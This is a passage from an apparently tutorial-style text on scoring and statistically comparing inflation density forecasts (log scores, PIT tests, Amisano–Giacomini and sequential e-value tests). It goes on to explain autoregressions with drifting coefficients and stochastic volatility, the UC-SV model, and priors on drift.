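The PIT and the log score are both related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the forecast density. Mitchell and Hall show that the density of the PIT at any point equals the ratio of the true density to the forecast density at the corresponding inflation rate. The expected logarithm of that ratio is the divergence, so testing whether the PITs are uniform amounts to testing whether the divergence is zero. A common version of this test, due to Berkowitz, converts each PIT into the standard normal value with that cumulative probability. For a normal forecast, this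 is the forecast error divided by the stated standard deviation. The test then checks whether the converted values have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation from one period to the next. It can miss errors of shape, such as skewness, that don't change the mean, variance or correlation.

Bao and colleagues recommend the PIT version of the divergence for judging whether a single model is adequate, and the direct version, the log score differential, for comparing models. Neither can replace the other. For example, a forecaster who issued the same long-run distribution of inflation every quarter could have a perfectly uniform PIT histogram, but the forecasts would be of little use because they would never respond to news.

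Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that splits the expected loss under any proper score into miscalibration, minus the forecaster's ability to distinguish between situations, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels out of the differential. A positive differential may therefore mean that a model has better information about future inflation than the benchmark, or merely that the benchmark's probabilities were less well calibrated.

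A model that fails a calibration test may still be the best available, since all the models may be wrong. But the failure shows that the model can be improved, and often where. In the ten quarters with nine outcomes at 2.3% and one at 4%, the benchmark and the candidate had similar average log scores, with a differential of −0.03. The average squared error, divided by the stated variance, should have been close to 1. It was 0.48 for the benchmark, which was too wide, and 1.92 for the candidate, which was too narrow. A forecaster with the same point forecast and a standard deviation of 0.69 would have beaten the benchmark's average log score by 0.11.

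## Computing, comparing and testing score differentials

The normal densities in the earlier examples have formulas, so their log scores take one line of arithmetic. Many models in the inflation literature produce density forecasts that have no such formula. For example, economists usually estimate an autoregression with drifting coefficients by Bayesian simulation, which produces thousands of draws of the model's parameters, each a plausible set of values given the data. The density forecast averages over all plausible parameter values, and the researcher has to approximate it from the draws before scoring it.

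### Log scores from simulation draws

For any one set of parameter values, including next quarter's volatility, the usual models imply a normal distribution for next quarter's inflation. Suppose that draw $i$ implies the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With $m$ draws, the researcher can average the normal densities at the outcome $y$,

$$\hat p(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\varphi\left(\frac{y-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

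and take the logarithm of the result. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call this the mixture-of-parameters estimate.

The logarithm must be taken after averaging the predictive densities across draws. If two draws give densities of 0.4 and 0.004 at the outcome, the log score is $\ln 0.202$, or −1.60. Averaging the two logarithms instead would give −3.22.

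The same method works at longer horizons. The researcher simulates inflation and volatility from each draw up to the quarter before the target, and given that simulated path, the distribution for the target quarter is again normal. For the year-on-year rate four quarters ahead, the path leaves only one of the four quarterly rates uncertain, so each normal curve is narrow and the average needs more draws to converge.

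Another approach is to simulate one inflation rate from each parameter draw and smooth the results with a kernel density estimate, which places a small normal curve on every simulated rate and averages the curves. The estimate works well near the centre of the distribution, where there are many simulated rates, but in the tails it depends on the values of a few extreme rates.

Suppose a model's density is a standard normal and inflation comes out 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The correct log score is −11.0. If the density is instead estimated by placing a small curve on each of 5,000 simulated rates, the largest rate will typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a common rule gives each curve a standard deviation of 0.19. The outcome is then so far beyond the last curve that the smoothed density gives a log score of about −17.8. Over 100 quarters, this one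 error lowers the average score by 0.07. If a single draw had landed at 4.3, the score would have been −8.3, which is too high. Averaging the conditional densities avoids the problem because each of these densities extends into the tail whether or not a simulated rate lands there.

Krüger and colleagues measured the difference in an experiment, repeated 1,000 times, where the true distribution was known to be a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. Judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 50 parameter draws typically approximated it better than 20,000 smoothed draws, though 150 were needed when judged by the CRPS. They also scored 74 forecasts of US GDP growth from an autoregression with two volatility regimes, using 16 simulation runs that differed only in their random seeds. The mixture-of-parameters scores varied least from run to run.

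That method also gives a noisy average at an extreme outcome if only a few draws have enough volatility to make that outcome plausible. Krüger and colleagues needed strict conditions, such as a bounded range of outcomes, to prove that the method converges under the log score, though they believe weaker ones would suffice. A researcher can check for noise by rerunning the simulation with a new seed and seeing whether the differential changes. The CRPS is less demanding because the researcher can compute it from the simulated rates without smoothing.

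As a shortcut, Clark and Ravazzolo score a normal density that has the same mean and variance as the forecast distribution. As Krüger and colleagues point out, this ranks models by the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which ignores skewness and fat tails. Suppose that volatility is uncertain, and the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The normal density then has a standard deviation of 1.12. It gives a log score of −7.4 instead of the correct −5.6 for an outcome four points from the mean, and −1.9 instead of −2.5 for an outcome 1.5 points away.

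Krüger and colleagues think the shortcut may do little harm with the log score. It could still matter in a severe recession, where it understates the density that a model with uncertain volatility assigns to the worst outcomes. This understatement may explain some of the very large losses that Clark and Ravazzolo report for such models of British GDP growth.

### Measures that resemble the average log score

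Published tables contain several quantities that are easy to confuse with the average log score. "Predictive likelihood" is another name for the density at the outcome, and the log of the average predictive likelihood is

$$\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t(y_t)\right).$$

This measure averages the densities before taking the logarithm. That order is right for combining draws within one quarter, because the draws together make up one forecast, but it is wrong for averaging across quarters. The logarithm doesn't change a ranking, so this measure ranks forecasters exactly as the average density does. The average density is the linear score, which rewards exaggerated confidence.

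The earlier example, with nine quarters at 2.3% and one at 4%, shows how much the log of the average density can differ from the average log score. The narrow candidate's average density was 0.600 and the benchmark's was 0.349, so the difference in logs is +0.54, while the average log score differential was −0.03. In the 4% quarter, the candidate's log score was 5.31 below the benchmark's, but that miss hardly affects the average density because a density can't fall below zero.

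A ratio of two average log scores is even harder to interpret, because changing the units shifts both scores by the same amount and so changes their ratio. The table shows the same two forecasts in four units.

| Unit of inflation | Benchmark | Model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent, annual rate | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Percent, quarterly rate | +0.19 | +0.29 | 1.54 | +0.10 |
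| Basis points, annual rate | −5.81 | −5.71 | 0.98 | +0.10 |
| Fraction (0.02 for 2%), annual rate | +3.41 | +3.51 | 1.03 | +0.10 |

Measured by the ratio of log scores, the model's advantage is 8%, 54%, 2% or 3%, depending on the unit. A ratio below 1 favours the model when the scores are negative, and a ratio above 1 favours it when they are positive. The ratio is undefined in a unit that gives the benchmark a score of zero. Ratios of RMSE or CRPS don't depend on the unit, because changing it multiplies both figures by the same number. Clark and Ravazzolo accordingly tabulate ratios for RMSE and CRPS and differences for log scores.

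A vector autoregression produces a joint density for all its variables, and its joint log score may rise because it predicts interest rates better, even if it predicts inflation no better. In *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model*, Cubadda, Grassi and Guardabascio (2022) use the log predictive likelihood to choose among versions of their model in an application with 215 series. To evaluate forecasts of inflation alone, a researcher has to score the marginal density of inflation, which is obtained by averaging over the other variables.

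### Choosing and changing the benchmark

A differential of +0.10 can be a strong result or a poor one, depending on the benchmark. Three benchmarks are common in work on inflation.

The no-change forecast sets future inflation equal to a recent rate. It's only a point forecast, so the researcher has to add a distribution around it, usually a normal one with a variance taken from past errors. The choice of variance can matter as much as the point forecast. If the standard deviation is twice the correct one, a competitor with the same point forecasts and the correct standard deviation has a score differential of +0.32.

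A benchmark autoregression with constant coefficients and a constant shock variance shows how much drifting parameters or extra predictors add to a familiar model. But when an expanding estimation window includes the volatile 1970s, the benchmark's densities are likely to be too wide in calmer decades. Almost any model with a changing variance will then score higher, even if its point forecasts are no more accurate.

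The UC-SV model splits inflation into a drifting trend and temporary noise, each with stochastic volatility. Because it already adapts the centre and width of its forecast density, it is usually a harder benchmark to beat, and a gain over it is stronger evidence for the value of what the larger model adds.

Readers don't have to accept the benchmark that a paper chose. If $D_{i,b}$ is the differential of model $i$ against benchmark $b$, its differential against another model $c$ is

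$$D_{i,c}=D_{i,b}-D_{c,b},$$

because the benchmark's score cancels. If a large model scores +0.25 against an AR, and the UC-SV model scores +0.20 against the same AR, the large model's differential against UC-SV is +0.05.

The subtraction is valid only if both differentials refer to the same inflation series, horizon, data vintage and evaluation period. Clark and Ravazzolo's results for British GDP growth one quarter ahead show how much the period can matter. In the sample ending in 2007, an AR with stochastic volatility scored 0.403 above the constant AR, and a model with occasional breaks in its coefficients and variance scored 0.025 below it, so the first model led the second by 0.43. In the sample extended to 2010, the differentials were +0.240 and −1.982, and the lead was 2.22.

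In the same tables, the autoregressions (ARs) and the vector autoregressions (VARs) have different baselines. To compare an AR with a VAR, a reader has to add each model's differential to the score of its baseline, then subtract one total from the other.

Calculating the standard error of the difference between two models' scores requires their quarterly scores, not just each model's standard error against the AR. If both of those standard errors are 0.06, the standard error of the difference is about 0.085 when the models' gains are unrelated, but much smaller when they gain and lose in the same quarters.

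### Testing the average difference

Luck could produce a positive differential even if the two forecasters were equally good. The usual test is the one by Amisano and Giacomini, with equal weights on all outcomes. Let $d_t$ be the difference in log scores in period $t$ and $\hat\sigma$ an estimate of its standard deviation. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{D_i}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt N}.$$

If the expected difference is zero, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Amisano and Giacomini describe the test as an extension of Vuong's likelihood ratio test to time series and out-of-sample forecasts. It allows for Bayesian estimates and for data whose distribution changes over time. In their application to US inflation, the best density forecasts came from a regime-switching Phillips curve (a model that relates inflation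 to economic slack) estimated by maximum likelihood.

Suppose that a model gains 0.08 per quarter on average and that the quarterly differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the quarters are independent, reaching $t=1.96$ takes

$$N=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.6}{0.08}\right)^2\approx216$$

quarters, or 54 years. With 100 quarters, $t$ is only 1.33, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.04 to +0.20. Even 216 quarters give no assurance of a significant result. If the true gain is 0.08, the estimated gain will fall short of 0.08 about half the time, and the test will then miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a researcher would need about 441 quarters.

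A log score gain of 0.08 is worth having, since by the conversion given earlier it corresponds to a cut in RMSE of almost 8%. So a statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that two inflation forecasters are equally good. In an evaluation of ordinary length, the confidence interval is more informative than the test result.

#### Estimation windows

Diks and colleagues state that the theory behind the test is simple when the forecast at any date depends only on a fixed number of the most recent observations, as it does with a rolling estimation window. The test then compares whole forecasting methods, including the choice of variables, estimation technique and window length, so errors in the estimated coefficients count as part of the method.

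With an expanding window, the estimates become more precise as the sample grows. If one model is a special case of the other and the extra coefficients are zero, the two forecasts converge, the score differences and their variance shrink towards zero, and $t$ need not be normally distributed. Many macroeconomic studies use expanding windows, so their significance tests are approximate. A model with drifting coefficients gives less weight to old data, which brings it closer to the required condition, but it still uses the whole sample to estimate how fast the coefficients drift.

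#### Overlapping forecasts

Consecutive forecasts of the year-on-year rate four quarters ahead have three quarters in common, so a single price shock affects four scores in a row. The usual correction replaces $\hat\sigma^2$ with an estimate of the long-run variance,

$$\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\gamma_j,$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the score differences and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ periods apart.

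The correction can be large. If each quarter brings an independent shock of the same size, forecast errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. When the score difference depends on the squared error, as it does for two normal densities with the same mean, its correlations are the squares of these, or 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. The long-run variance is then 2.75 times the ordinary variance, and the 216 quarters become 594.

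Estimating the covariances adds further error. Researchers often give declining weights to covariances at longer lags to keep the estimated variance positive. With weights of three-quarters, one-half and one-quarter, the factor in this example would be 2.1 instead of 2.75, and $t$ would be about 14% too large.

### Nested models and large sets of models

An AR with constant coefficients is nested in an AR with drifting coefficients, as the special case with zero drift. Tests comparing such models need a clearly stated hypothesis. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2019) distinguishes accuracy in population, with the true parameter values, from accuracy in finite samples, with the estimated ones.

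If the coefficients never drift, both models are equally accurate in population. In practice the drifting model will usually forecast slightly worse, because it treats some of the noise as movement in the coefficients. Its expected differential is therefore negative, and an average close to zero is weak evidence that the coefficients do drift. A test of accuracy in population has to allow for this loss of accuracy, by correcting for estimation error or using special critical values. The Amisano–Giacomini test compares accuracy with estimated parameters, which is what matters to a central bank forecasting next quarter's inflation.

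Comparing more models with one benchmark raises the chance that at least one will appear better by luck. If 20 models are no better than the benchmark and their results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass a 5% test is 64%. If each differential has a standard error of 0.06, as it would with 100 quarters and a standard deviation of 0.6, the best of these 20 models will show a gain of about 0.11 on average.

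Bao and colleagues deal with this by adapting White's "reality check" to density forecasts. The null hypothesis is that no model is more accurate than the benchmark, and the test statistic is based on the largest gain. To estimate how large that gain would be by chance, a researcher shifts each model's average score difference to zero, repeatedly resamples blocks of quarters, and records the largest average each time. Each resample uses the same quarters for every model, so the method accounts for similar models succeeding and failing together.

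The reality check can only account for models that the researcher includes. Cubadda and colleagues disclose that they ranked 80 specifications before choosing one, but readers often don't know how many versions researchers tried. Rossi notes that out-of-sample evaluation reduces the danger of chance findings but doesn't remove it, because researchers can also search for the model that did best out of sample.

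### Gains that come and go

An average can hide when a model earned its advantage. The simplest remedy is a plot of the cumulative score difference,

$$C_k=\sum_{t=1}^{k}d_t.$$

The line showing the cumulative score differential rises while the model is beating the benchmark and falls while it is losing. A steady rise means the gains were regular, and a jump means a single quarter produced them. The line's final height divided by the number of quarters is the average differential. For one-step-ahead forecasts from Bayesian models, the line also traces the log Bayes factor as evidence accumulates.

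Clark and Ravazzolo compared the one-step-ahead scores of two US vector autoregressions for 2006–2010, one with stochastic volatility and one with constant volatility. Before the financial crisis, the stochastic volatility model generally scored better because its volatility estimates had fallen as the economy became calmer, which narrowed its densities. The crisis then produced outcomes that these narrower densities had made very unlikely, and the constant-volatility model tended to score better for a few quarters. After that, the stochastic volatility model's densities had widened enough for it to score better again.

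The inflation data for 2020–2022 can have a similar effect. In the euro area evaluation with 175 monthly forecasts up to April 2025, those three years account for about a fifth of the outcomes but can account for a much larger share of the total score difference. A model whose predictive densities had narrowed during the calm 2010s could lose years of small gains when prices surged.

The $t$ statistic handles such episodes badly. Suppose that a model gains 0.05 in each of 99 quarters and loses 20 in the hundredth. A loss of that size is possible, since the narrow candidate in the earlier example lost 23.3 when inflation came out at 6%. The average differential is −0.15, but the single large loss also raises the standard deviation to 2.0, so $t$ is only −0.75. A larger loss would move $t$ closer to −1 but never to −1.96. A researcher who looked only at significance would conclude that the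 two forecasters were about equally good.

Dropping 2020–2022 because inflation was surprising means selecting quarters by their outcomes, which favours overconfident forecasters. It is better to report results for both the full sample and the sample up to 2019, and to show the cumulative plot.

#### Tests for changing performance

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, turned the inspection of such plots into formal tests. Their Fluctuation test computes the $t$ statistic in a window of, say, 40 quarters, moves the window forward one quarter at a time, and compares the largest value with a critical value that is higher than usual because the test searches over many windows. Very short windows make the test unreliable. The One-Time Reversal test is better suited to a single abrupt change. It splits the sample at each possible date, tests whether the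 average difference is zero both before and after, and estimates the time of the switch as the date with the strongest evidence against this.

Rossi explains the tests with squared errors, but Giacomini and Rossi's 2007 draft, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, allows a general loss function, so a researcher can use the log score with its sign reversed. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend applying standard tests for a change in the mean directly to the loss differences.

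An average over a whole sample can hide periods when one model forecast better than another. For example, Rossi compared a no-change forecast of the pound–dollar exchange rate with a model based on the difference between British and American interest rates. Over the whole sample from 1973, the mean squared errors were almost identical, 0.0245 and 0.0249, and conventional tests showed no significant difference. But the Fluctuation test showed that the interest-rate model had been better in the mid-1980s and not afterwards.

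Rossi also warns against testing for breaks in a model's coefficients instead, since such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For instance, a model with a constant coefficient on oil prices may beat an AR only in years when oil prices move a lot, so its relative performance changes without any break in its coefficients.

### Testing as the data arrive

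All these tests assume that the researcher fixed the evaluation period in advance. A central bank that scores its models every quarter and acts as soon as one looks bad has not done this. If it applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first rejection, its risk of a false alarm is about 19%.

E-values avoid this. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* likens it to a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis, on which nobody can expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. Reinvesting the money each quarter means multiplying the e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The bank can therefore check the product after every quarter and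 reject the hypothesis as soon as it reaches 20.

The ratio of a model's one-step-ahead density to the benchmark's, evaluated at the outcome, is an e-value for the hypothesis that the benchmark's density is the true one. If that hypothesis holds, the expected ratio is $\int p_b\,(p_i/p_b)\,dy$, which is at most 1. The bank could therefore reject the hypothesis once the cumulative score difference reached $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. However, the hypothesis is strict and can be false even when the benchmark has the better expected score.

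Other methods test the relative performance of two forecasters directly. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops confidence intervals for the average score difference that remain valid whenever the researcher checks the results. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) uses e-values to compare forecasts of the probability of an event, such as inflation above 3%. Log scores for full densities are harder to handle without further assumptions, because the differences between them can be arbitrarily large and a single future quarter could reverse any average.

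Overlapping forecasts also complicate this approach. With quarterly forecasts four quarters ahead, the bank can divide the e-values into four sequences, each using every fourth quarter, multiply within each sequence and average the four products. The average is a valid e-value, but Ville's inequality no longer applies to it directly. One valid rule for continuous monitoring is to average the highest value each product has reached so far and raise the threshold by a factor of $e\ln 4$, from 20 to about 75. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applied this approach to calibration and detected failures around structural breaks that full-sample tests often missed.

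## How an autoregression with drifting coefficients and volatility makes a density forecast

The AR(2) that Bernardi and colleagues found hard to beat is an ordinary autoregression whose coefficients and shock variance can change every quarter. With constant coefficients, an autoregression with $p$ lags is

$$y_t=b_0+b_1y_{t-1}+\dots+b_py_{t-p}+v_t,\qquad v_t\sim N(0,\lambda).$$

Here $y_t$ is inflation and the shock $v_t$ is the part of it that past inflation doesn't predict. With a single lag, the long-run mean of inflation is $b_0/(1-b_1)$, and $b_1$ is the share of a deviation from that mean that survives into the next quarter. A small change in one coefficient can make a large difference to the forecast. If $b_0=0.4$ and $b_1=0.8$, the mean is 2% and a deviation halves in about three quarters. If $b_1$ rises to 0.9, the mean becomes 4% and a deviation takes more than twice as long to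 halve.

### Letting the coefficients and the variance drift

In the drifting version, the coefficients carry a time subscript. Collecting them in a vector $b_t$, the model adds the equation

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+n_t,\qquad n_t\sim N(0,Q).$$

Each quarter, each coefficient equals its value in the previous quarter plus a small random step. The matrix $Q$ sets the typical size of the steps. The coefficients therefore follow a random walk and have no normal level to return to. Delle Monache and Petrella (2016), in *Adaptive models and heavy tails*, defend this assumption by arguing that most changes in economic policy permanently alter people's behaviour.

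The shock variance gets a similar equation, in logarithms:

$$v_t=\sqrt{\lambda_t}\,\epsilon_t,\quad \epsilon_t\sim N(0,1),\qquad \ln\lambda_t=\ln\lambda_{t-1}+\nu_t,\quad \nu_t\sim N(0,\phi).$$

Taking logarithms keeps the variance positive and makes its changes proportional. If $\phi=0.04$, the log variance typically moves by 0.2 in a quarter, so the standard deviation of the shock moves by about 10%. This drift in the variance is called stochastic volatility. An AR-SV model includes it but keeps the coefficients constant, while an AR-TVP-SV model lets the coefficients drift too.

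Delle Monache and Petrella repeat a warning by Stock that a model with drifting coefficients and a constant variance is likely to overstate how much the coefficients drift. Because its variance is fixed, such a model can account for a run of large errors in a turbulent period only as bad luck or as movement in the coefficients.

### The UC-SV model

The UC-SV model, which Stock and Watson introduced in 2007, drops the lags and keeps a drifting mean:

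$$\pi_t=\tau_t+\eta_t,\qquad \tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t.$$

Inflation $\pi_t$ is the sum of a trend $\tau_t$ and noise $\eta_t$ that lasts one quarter. Both $\eta_t$ and the trend innovation $\varepsilon_t$ are normal, each with its own stochastic volatility, and each log variance follows a random walk whose steps have variance $\gamma$. The forecast at every horizon is centred on the latest estimate of the trend.

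Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, describes UC-SV as a workhorse in central banks and points out that its trend is a time-varying intercept, which puts it in the same family as the drifting AR. An important difference for forecasting is that UC-SV lets the variance of the trend's steps change over time, so the trend can be almost still for years and then move quickly. In the drifting AR, the variance of the coefficients' steps is constant, so they are as likely to move in a calm decade as in a turbulent one.

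The only parameter to set is $\gamma$, and its value is easy to misread. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) gives it as 0.2, while Stock and Watson give 0.04 in a survey of inflation forecasting. The two figures agree if 0.2 is the standard deviation of the steps and 0.04 is their variance. Entering 0.2 as the variance would let volatility move by about 22% in a typical quarter instead of 10%.

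### An example with fixed volatilities

If the volatilities are constant and known, the UC-SV forecast needs no simulation. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the trend innovations one of 0.2. Let $P$ be the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about this quarter's trend before she sees the inflation figure. When the figure arrives, she moves her estimate of the trend by a share

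$$K=\frac{P}{P+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

of the surprise. Her uncertainty falls to $(1-K)P$, then rises by $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ because the trend takes another step. After enough quarters the fall and the rise balance, which gives

$$P=\tfrac12\left(\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{\sigma_\varepsilon^4+4\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_\eta^2}\right)\approx0.181,\qquad K\approx0.22.$$

If a forecaster put the trend at 2% and inflation comes out at 3%, she raises her forecast for every later quarter to 2.22%. Her estimate is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that shrink by 22% for each quarter further back, so the latest three quarters carry a little over half of the total weight.

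The forecast variance $h$ quarters ahead is $P+(h-1)\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_\eta^2$. The table gives the results for the example and for two variations.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Trend innovation (standard deviation) | Share of a surprise passed to the trend | Forecast standard deviation, 1 quarter | Forecast standard deviation, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 22% | 0.91 | 1.05 |
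| 1.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 39% | 1.02 | 1.47 |

Doubling the noise makes the forecaster react about half as much to each surprise and almost doubles the width of her density at short horizons. Once the higher noise has lasted for some time, she moves her trend estimate by 12% of each surprise. In the first noisy quarter she should move it by less than 7%, because the estimate is still as precise as it was in the calm period. Doubling the trend innovations instead makes her react more, and most of the extra width appears at the longer horizon.

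In the full model, the forecaster has to infer both volatilities from the inflation figures. A three-point surprise might be a burst of noise, a jump in the trend or an unlucky draw with no change in either volatility. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* notes that a large enough outlier makes estimated volatility spike even when nothing lasting has happened. The density is then too wide for the next few quarters.

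### Estimation and simulation

An AR(4) with an intercept has five coefficients and a variance in every quarter, all of them unobserved. A sample of 226 quarters, about the longest that Clark and Ravazzolo use, therefore has 1,356 unobserved values. The random walks make estimation possible by linking each quarter's values to those in the adjacent quarters.

The usual simulation method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws one group of unknowns at a time:

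1. Given a path for the variance and values for $Q$ and $\phi$, draw a path for the coefficients. The Kalman filter, which generalizes the updating in the example, runs forward through the data, and a second pass runs backward so that later data also inform the earlier coefficients.
2. Given the coefficients, calculate the shocks and draw a path for the variance that is consistent with their size.
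3. Given both paths, draw $Q$ and $\phi$ from the size of the steps in them, then return to the first stage.

After many rounds, the draws represent the distribution of all the unknowns given the data. Clark and Ravazzolo run 101,000 rounds for the AR-TVP-SV model and discard the first 1,000. Because successive draws resemble each other, they keep only every twentieth of the rest, which leaves 5,000. The computing time is modest. In *The Stochastic Volatility in Mean Model with Time-Varying Parameters*, Chan (2015) reports that 10,000 draws of a related model, using 262 quarters of US inflation, take about 31 seconds on a desktop computer.

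The researcher takes the latest coefficients and variance from each retained draw and simulates future inflation. She adds a random step to the coefficients and another to the log variance, draws a shock with the new variance, and calculates next quarter's inflation. She then uses that figure as a lag for the following quarter and repeats the procedure up to the longest horizon. The 5,000 simulated inflation rates for a given quarter are draws from its density forecast. For a year-on-year rate, she averages the four quarterly rates along each path before pooling the paths, because the quarters on a path share coefficients and affect one another.

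*Bayesian Fan Charts for U.K. Inflation* (Cogley, Morozov and Sargent, 2003) applies this method to a three-variable VAR and separates three sources of uncertainty: future shocks, imperfect knowledge of the current parameters, and future drift in the coefficients. The first example with fixed volatilities gives an idea of their relative size. One quarter ahead, noise contributes 78% of the forecast variance, uncertainty about the current trend 17%, and future drift 5%. Eight quarters ahead, the shares are 58%, 13% and 29%.

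#### Fat tails

Each simulated path has normally distributed shocks, but the paths differ in variance, so pooling them gives a density with fatter tails and a taller centre than a normal density with the same standard deviation. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the pooled standard deviation was 1.12. The probability of an outcome more than three pooled standard deviations from the mean is about 1.3%, compared with 0.27% for a normal density, and almost all of that probability comes from the high-volatility paths.

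A standard measure of fat tails is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For a shock with random variance $\lambda$, it is

$$3\,\frac{E[\lambda^2]}{(E[\lambda])^2},$$

which is above 3 unless $\lambda$ is constant. If the forecaster knows today's variance and $\phi=0.04$, the kurtosis is 3.1 for a shock one quarter ahead and 4.1 for a shock eight quarters ahead. Uncertainty about today's variance and about the coefficients makes the tails fatter still.

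#### Freezing the coefficients

Forecasters commonly ignore future drift and hold the coefficients at their latest estimates. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change* (D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone, 2009) does this for forecasts up to three years ahead. The simplification is mild there because the paper evaluates only point forecasts, and the expected value of a coefficient that follows a random walk is its current value.

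For density forecasts, freezing the trend does more harm at longer horizons. If the forecaster in the first example froze the trend, her forecast standard deviation would be 0.88 at every horizon, which is close to the correct 0.91 one quarter ahead but well short of 1.05 eight quarters ahead. Her expected loss in log score would be less than 0.001 at one quarter and about 0.03 at eight.

### Priors that limit drift

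With so many unobserved values, the model could fit almost any movement in inflation as a change in the coefficients. Bayesian researchers guard against this with a prior, a distribution representing their beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data. The prior for $Q$ matters most.

Many models with drifting coefficients and volatility follow Primiceri's influential 2005 VAR. In one version, *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) fits a VAR with constant parameters to data from 1954 to 1964, then multiplies the estimated variances of the coefficients by $0.01^2$ to set the scale of the drift. This centres the prior on quarterly steps of roughly 1% of a coefficient's standard error. If the steps were exactly 1%, a coefficient would typically move by about an eighth of a standard error in forty years.

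The data can partly override such a conservative prior. D'Agostino and colleagues used the same setting for US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. Many of the estimated coefficients were almost constant, but about four moved a lot.

Still, Hardy and Korobilis (2025) warn in *Learning from crises* that small changes in the prior for the drift can lead to very different estimates. They also find that the intercepts of a drifting VAR are much flatter than the trend in a UC-SV model. They explain that a VAR has many coefficients, and a prior tight enough to restrain them all also restrains the intercepts, which probably should move. A small AR has less need for such a tight prior.

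Even with the same model and data, the estimation method can affect how much the coefficients appear to drift. *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (2026) compares five methods on a US inflation regression. The estimate of the parameter that controls drift in the intercept was 0.014 with MCMC and 0.000001 with two of the other methods, which means practically no drift. For the first lag of inflation, the same three methods gave 0.0011, 0.0006 and 0.0006. A finding that the mean of inflation drifts, or that it doesn't, may therefore be a result of the method used.

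With newer priors, how much the coefficients drift depends more on the data. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes hierarchical priors that can hold some coefficients constant while others drift, and dynamic priors that smooth heavily in quiet periods and less around major events.

### Explosive draws

A random walk can carry the coefficients into an explosive region, where inflation would grow without limit. In an AR with one lag, this happens when $b_1$ exceeds 1. With $b_1=0.95$, a deviation of one point shrinks to 0.54 points after twelve quarters, and with $b_1=1.05$ it grows to 1.80. A few explosive draws can therefore dominate the tails of a long-horizon density, although they hardly affect next quarter's.

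Cogley and colleagues impose a barrier that gives zero prior probability to any history in which the coefficients become explosive. The barrier also reduces the estimated drift, because large values of $Q$ are more likely to produce an explosive path at some point, so the prior shifts towards smaller ones. They consider explosive behaviour implausible for British inflation, but say that for other economies this is a matter of judgement. A forecaster in a country with a history of hyperinflation might well keep the explosive draws.

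D'Agostino and colleagues compared forecasts with and without explosive draws, using US data for 1970–2007. For their VAR's inflation forecasts three years ahead, the mean squared error relative to a no-change forecast was 0.72 without explosive draws and 0.92 with them. One quarter ahead, it was 0.86 either way. For the drifting AR, keeping the explosive draws made almost no difference even at three years (1.00 against 1.02). So the treatment of explosive draws probably matters little for a small model at short horizons.

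When many draws are explosive, discarding them wastes computing time, which is one of Delle Monache and Petrella's objections to the Bayesian approach. Their own model restricts the coefficients so that they can't become explosive.

### Other ways of modelling change

#### Volatility

GARCH models calculate the variance from past shocks:

$$h_t=a_0+a_1v_{t-1}^2+a_2h_{t-1}.$$

The GARCH variance has no random step of its own, so given the parameters, next quarter's density is exactly normal. A fixed formula also determines how the variance responds to a surprise. With $a_0=0.032$, $a_1=0.15$ and $a_2=0.80$, the long-run standard deviation is 0.8, and a single surprise of three points raises next quarter's standard deviation from that level to 1.38. A stochastic volatility model allows for the possibility that the surprise was an unlucky draw. Because $a_1+a_2$ is below 1, the GARCH variance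 is expected to return to its long-run level, with half of the excess gone after about 14 quarters.

Stochastic volatility can also be mean-reverting. In Chan's model, log variance moves part of the way back to a fixed mean each quarter, and volatility can also affect the level of inflation. Clark and Ravazzolo try persistence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in their VARs. At 0.9, 43% of a deviation in log variance is expected to remain after eight quarters, and at 0.5 almost none is. With the usual random walk, the whole deviation is expected to remain. The expected variance even rises, by 17% over eight quarters if $\phi=0.04$, because an increase in log variance raises the variance by more than an equally likely decrease of the same size lowers it.

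#### Occasional breaks

Some models replace frequent small steps with rare larger ones. In Clark and Ravazzolo's version, each coefficient moves only in quarters when a hidden switch is on. Their prior implies a break in any one coefficient about every 38 quarters and a break in the variance about every five.

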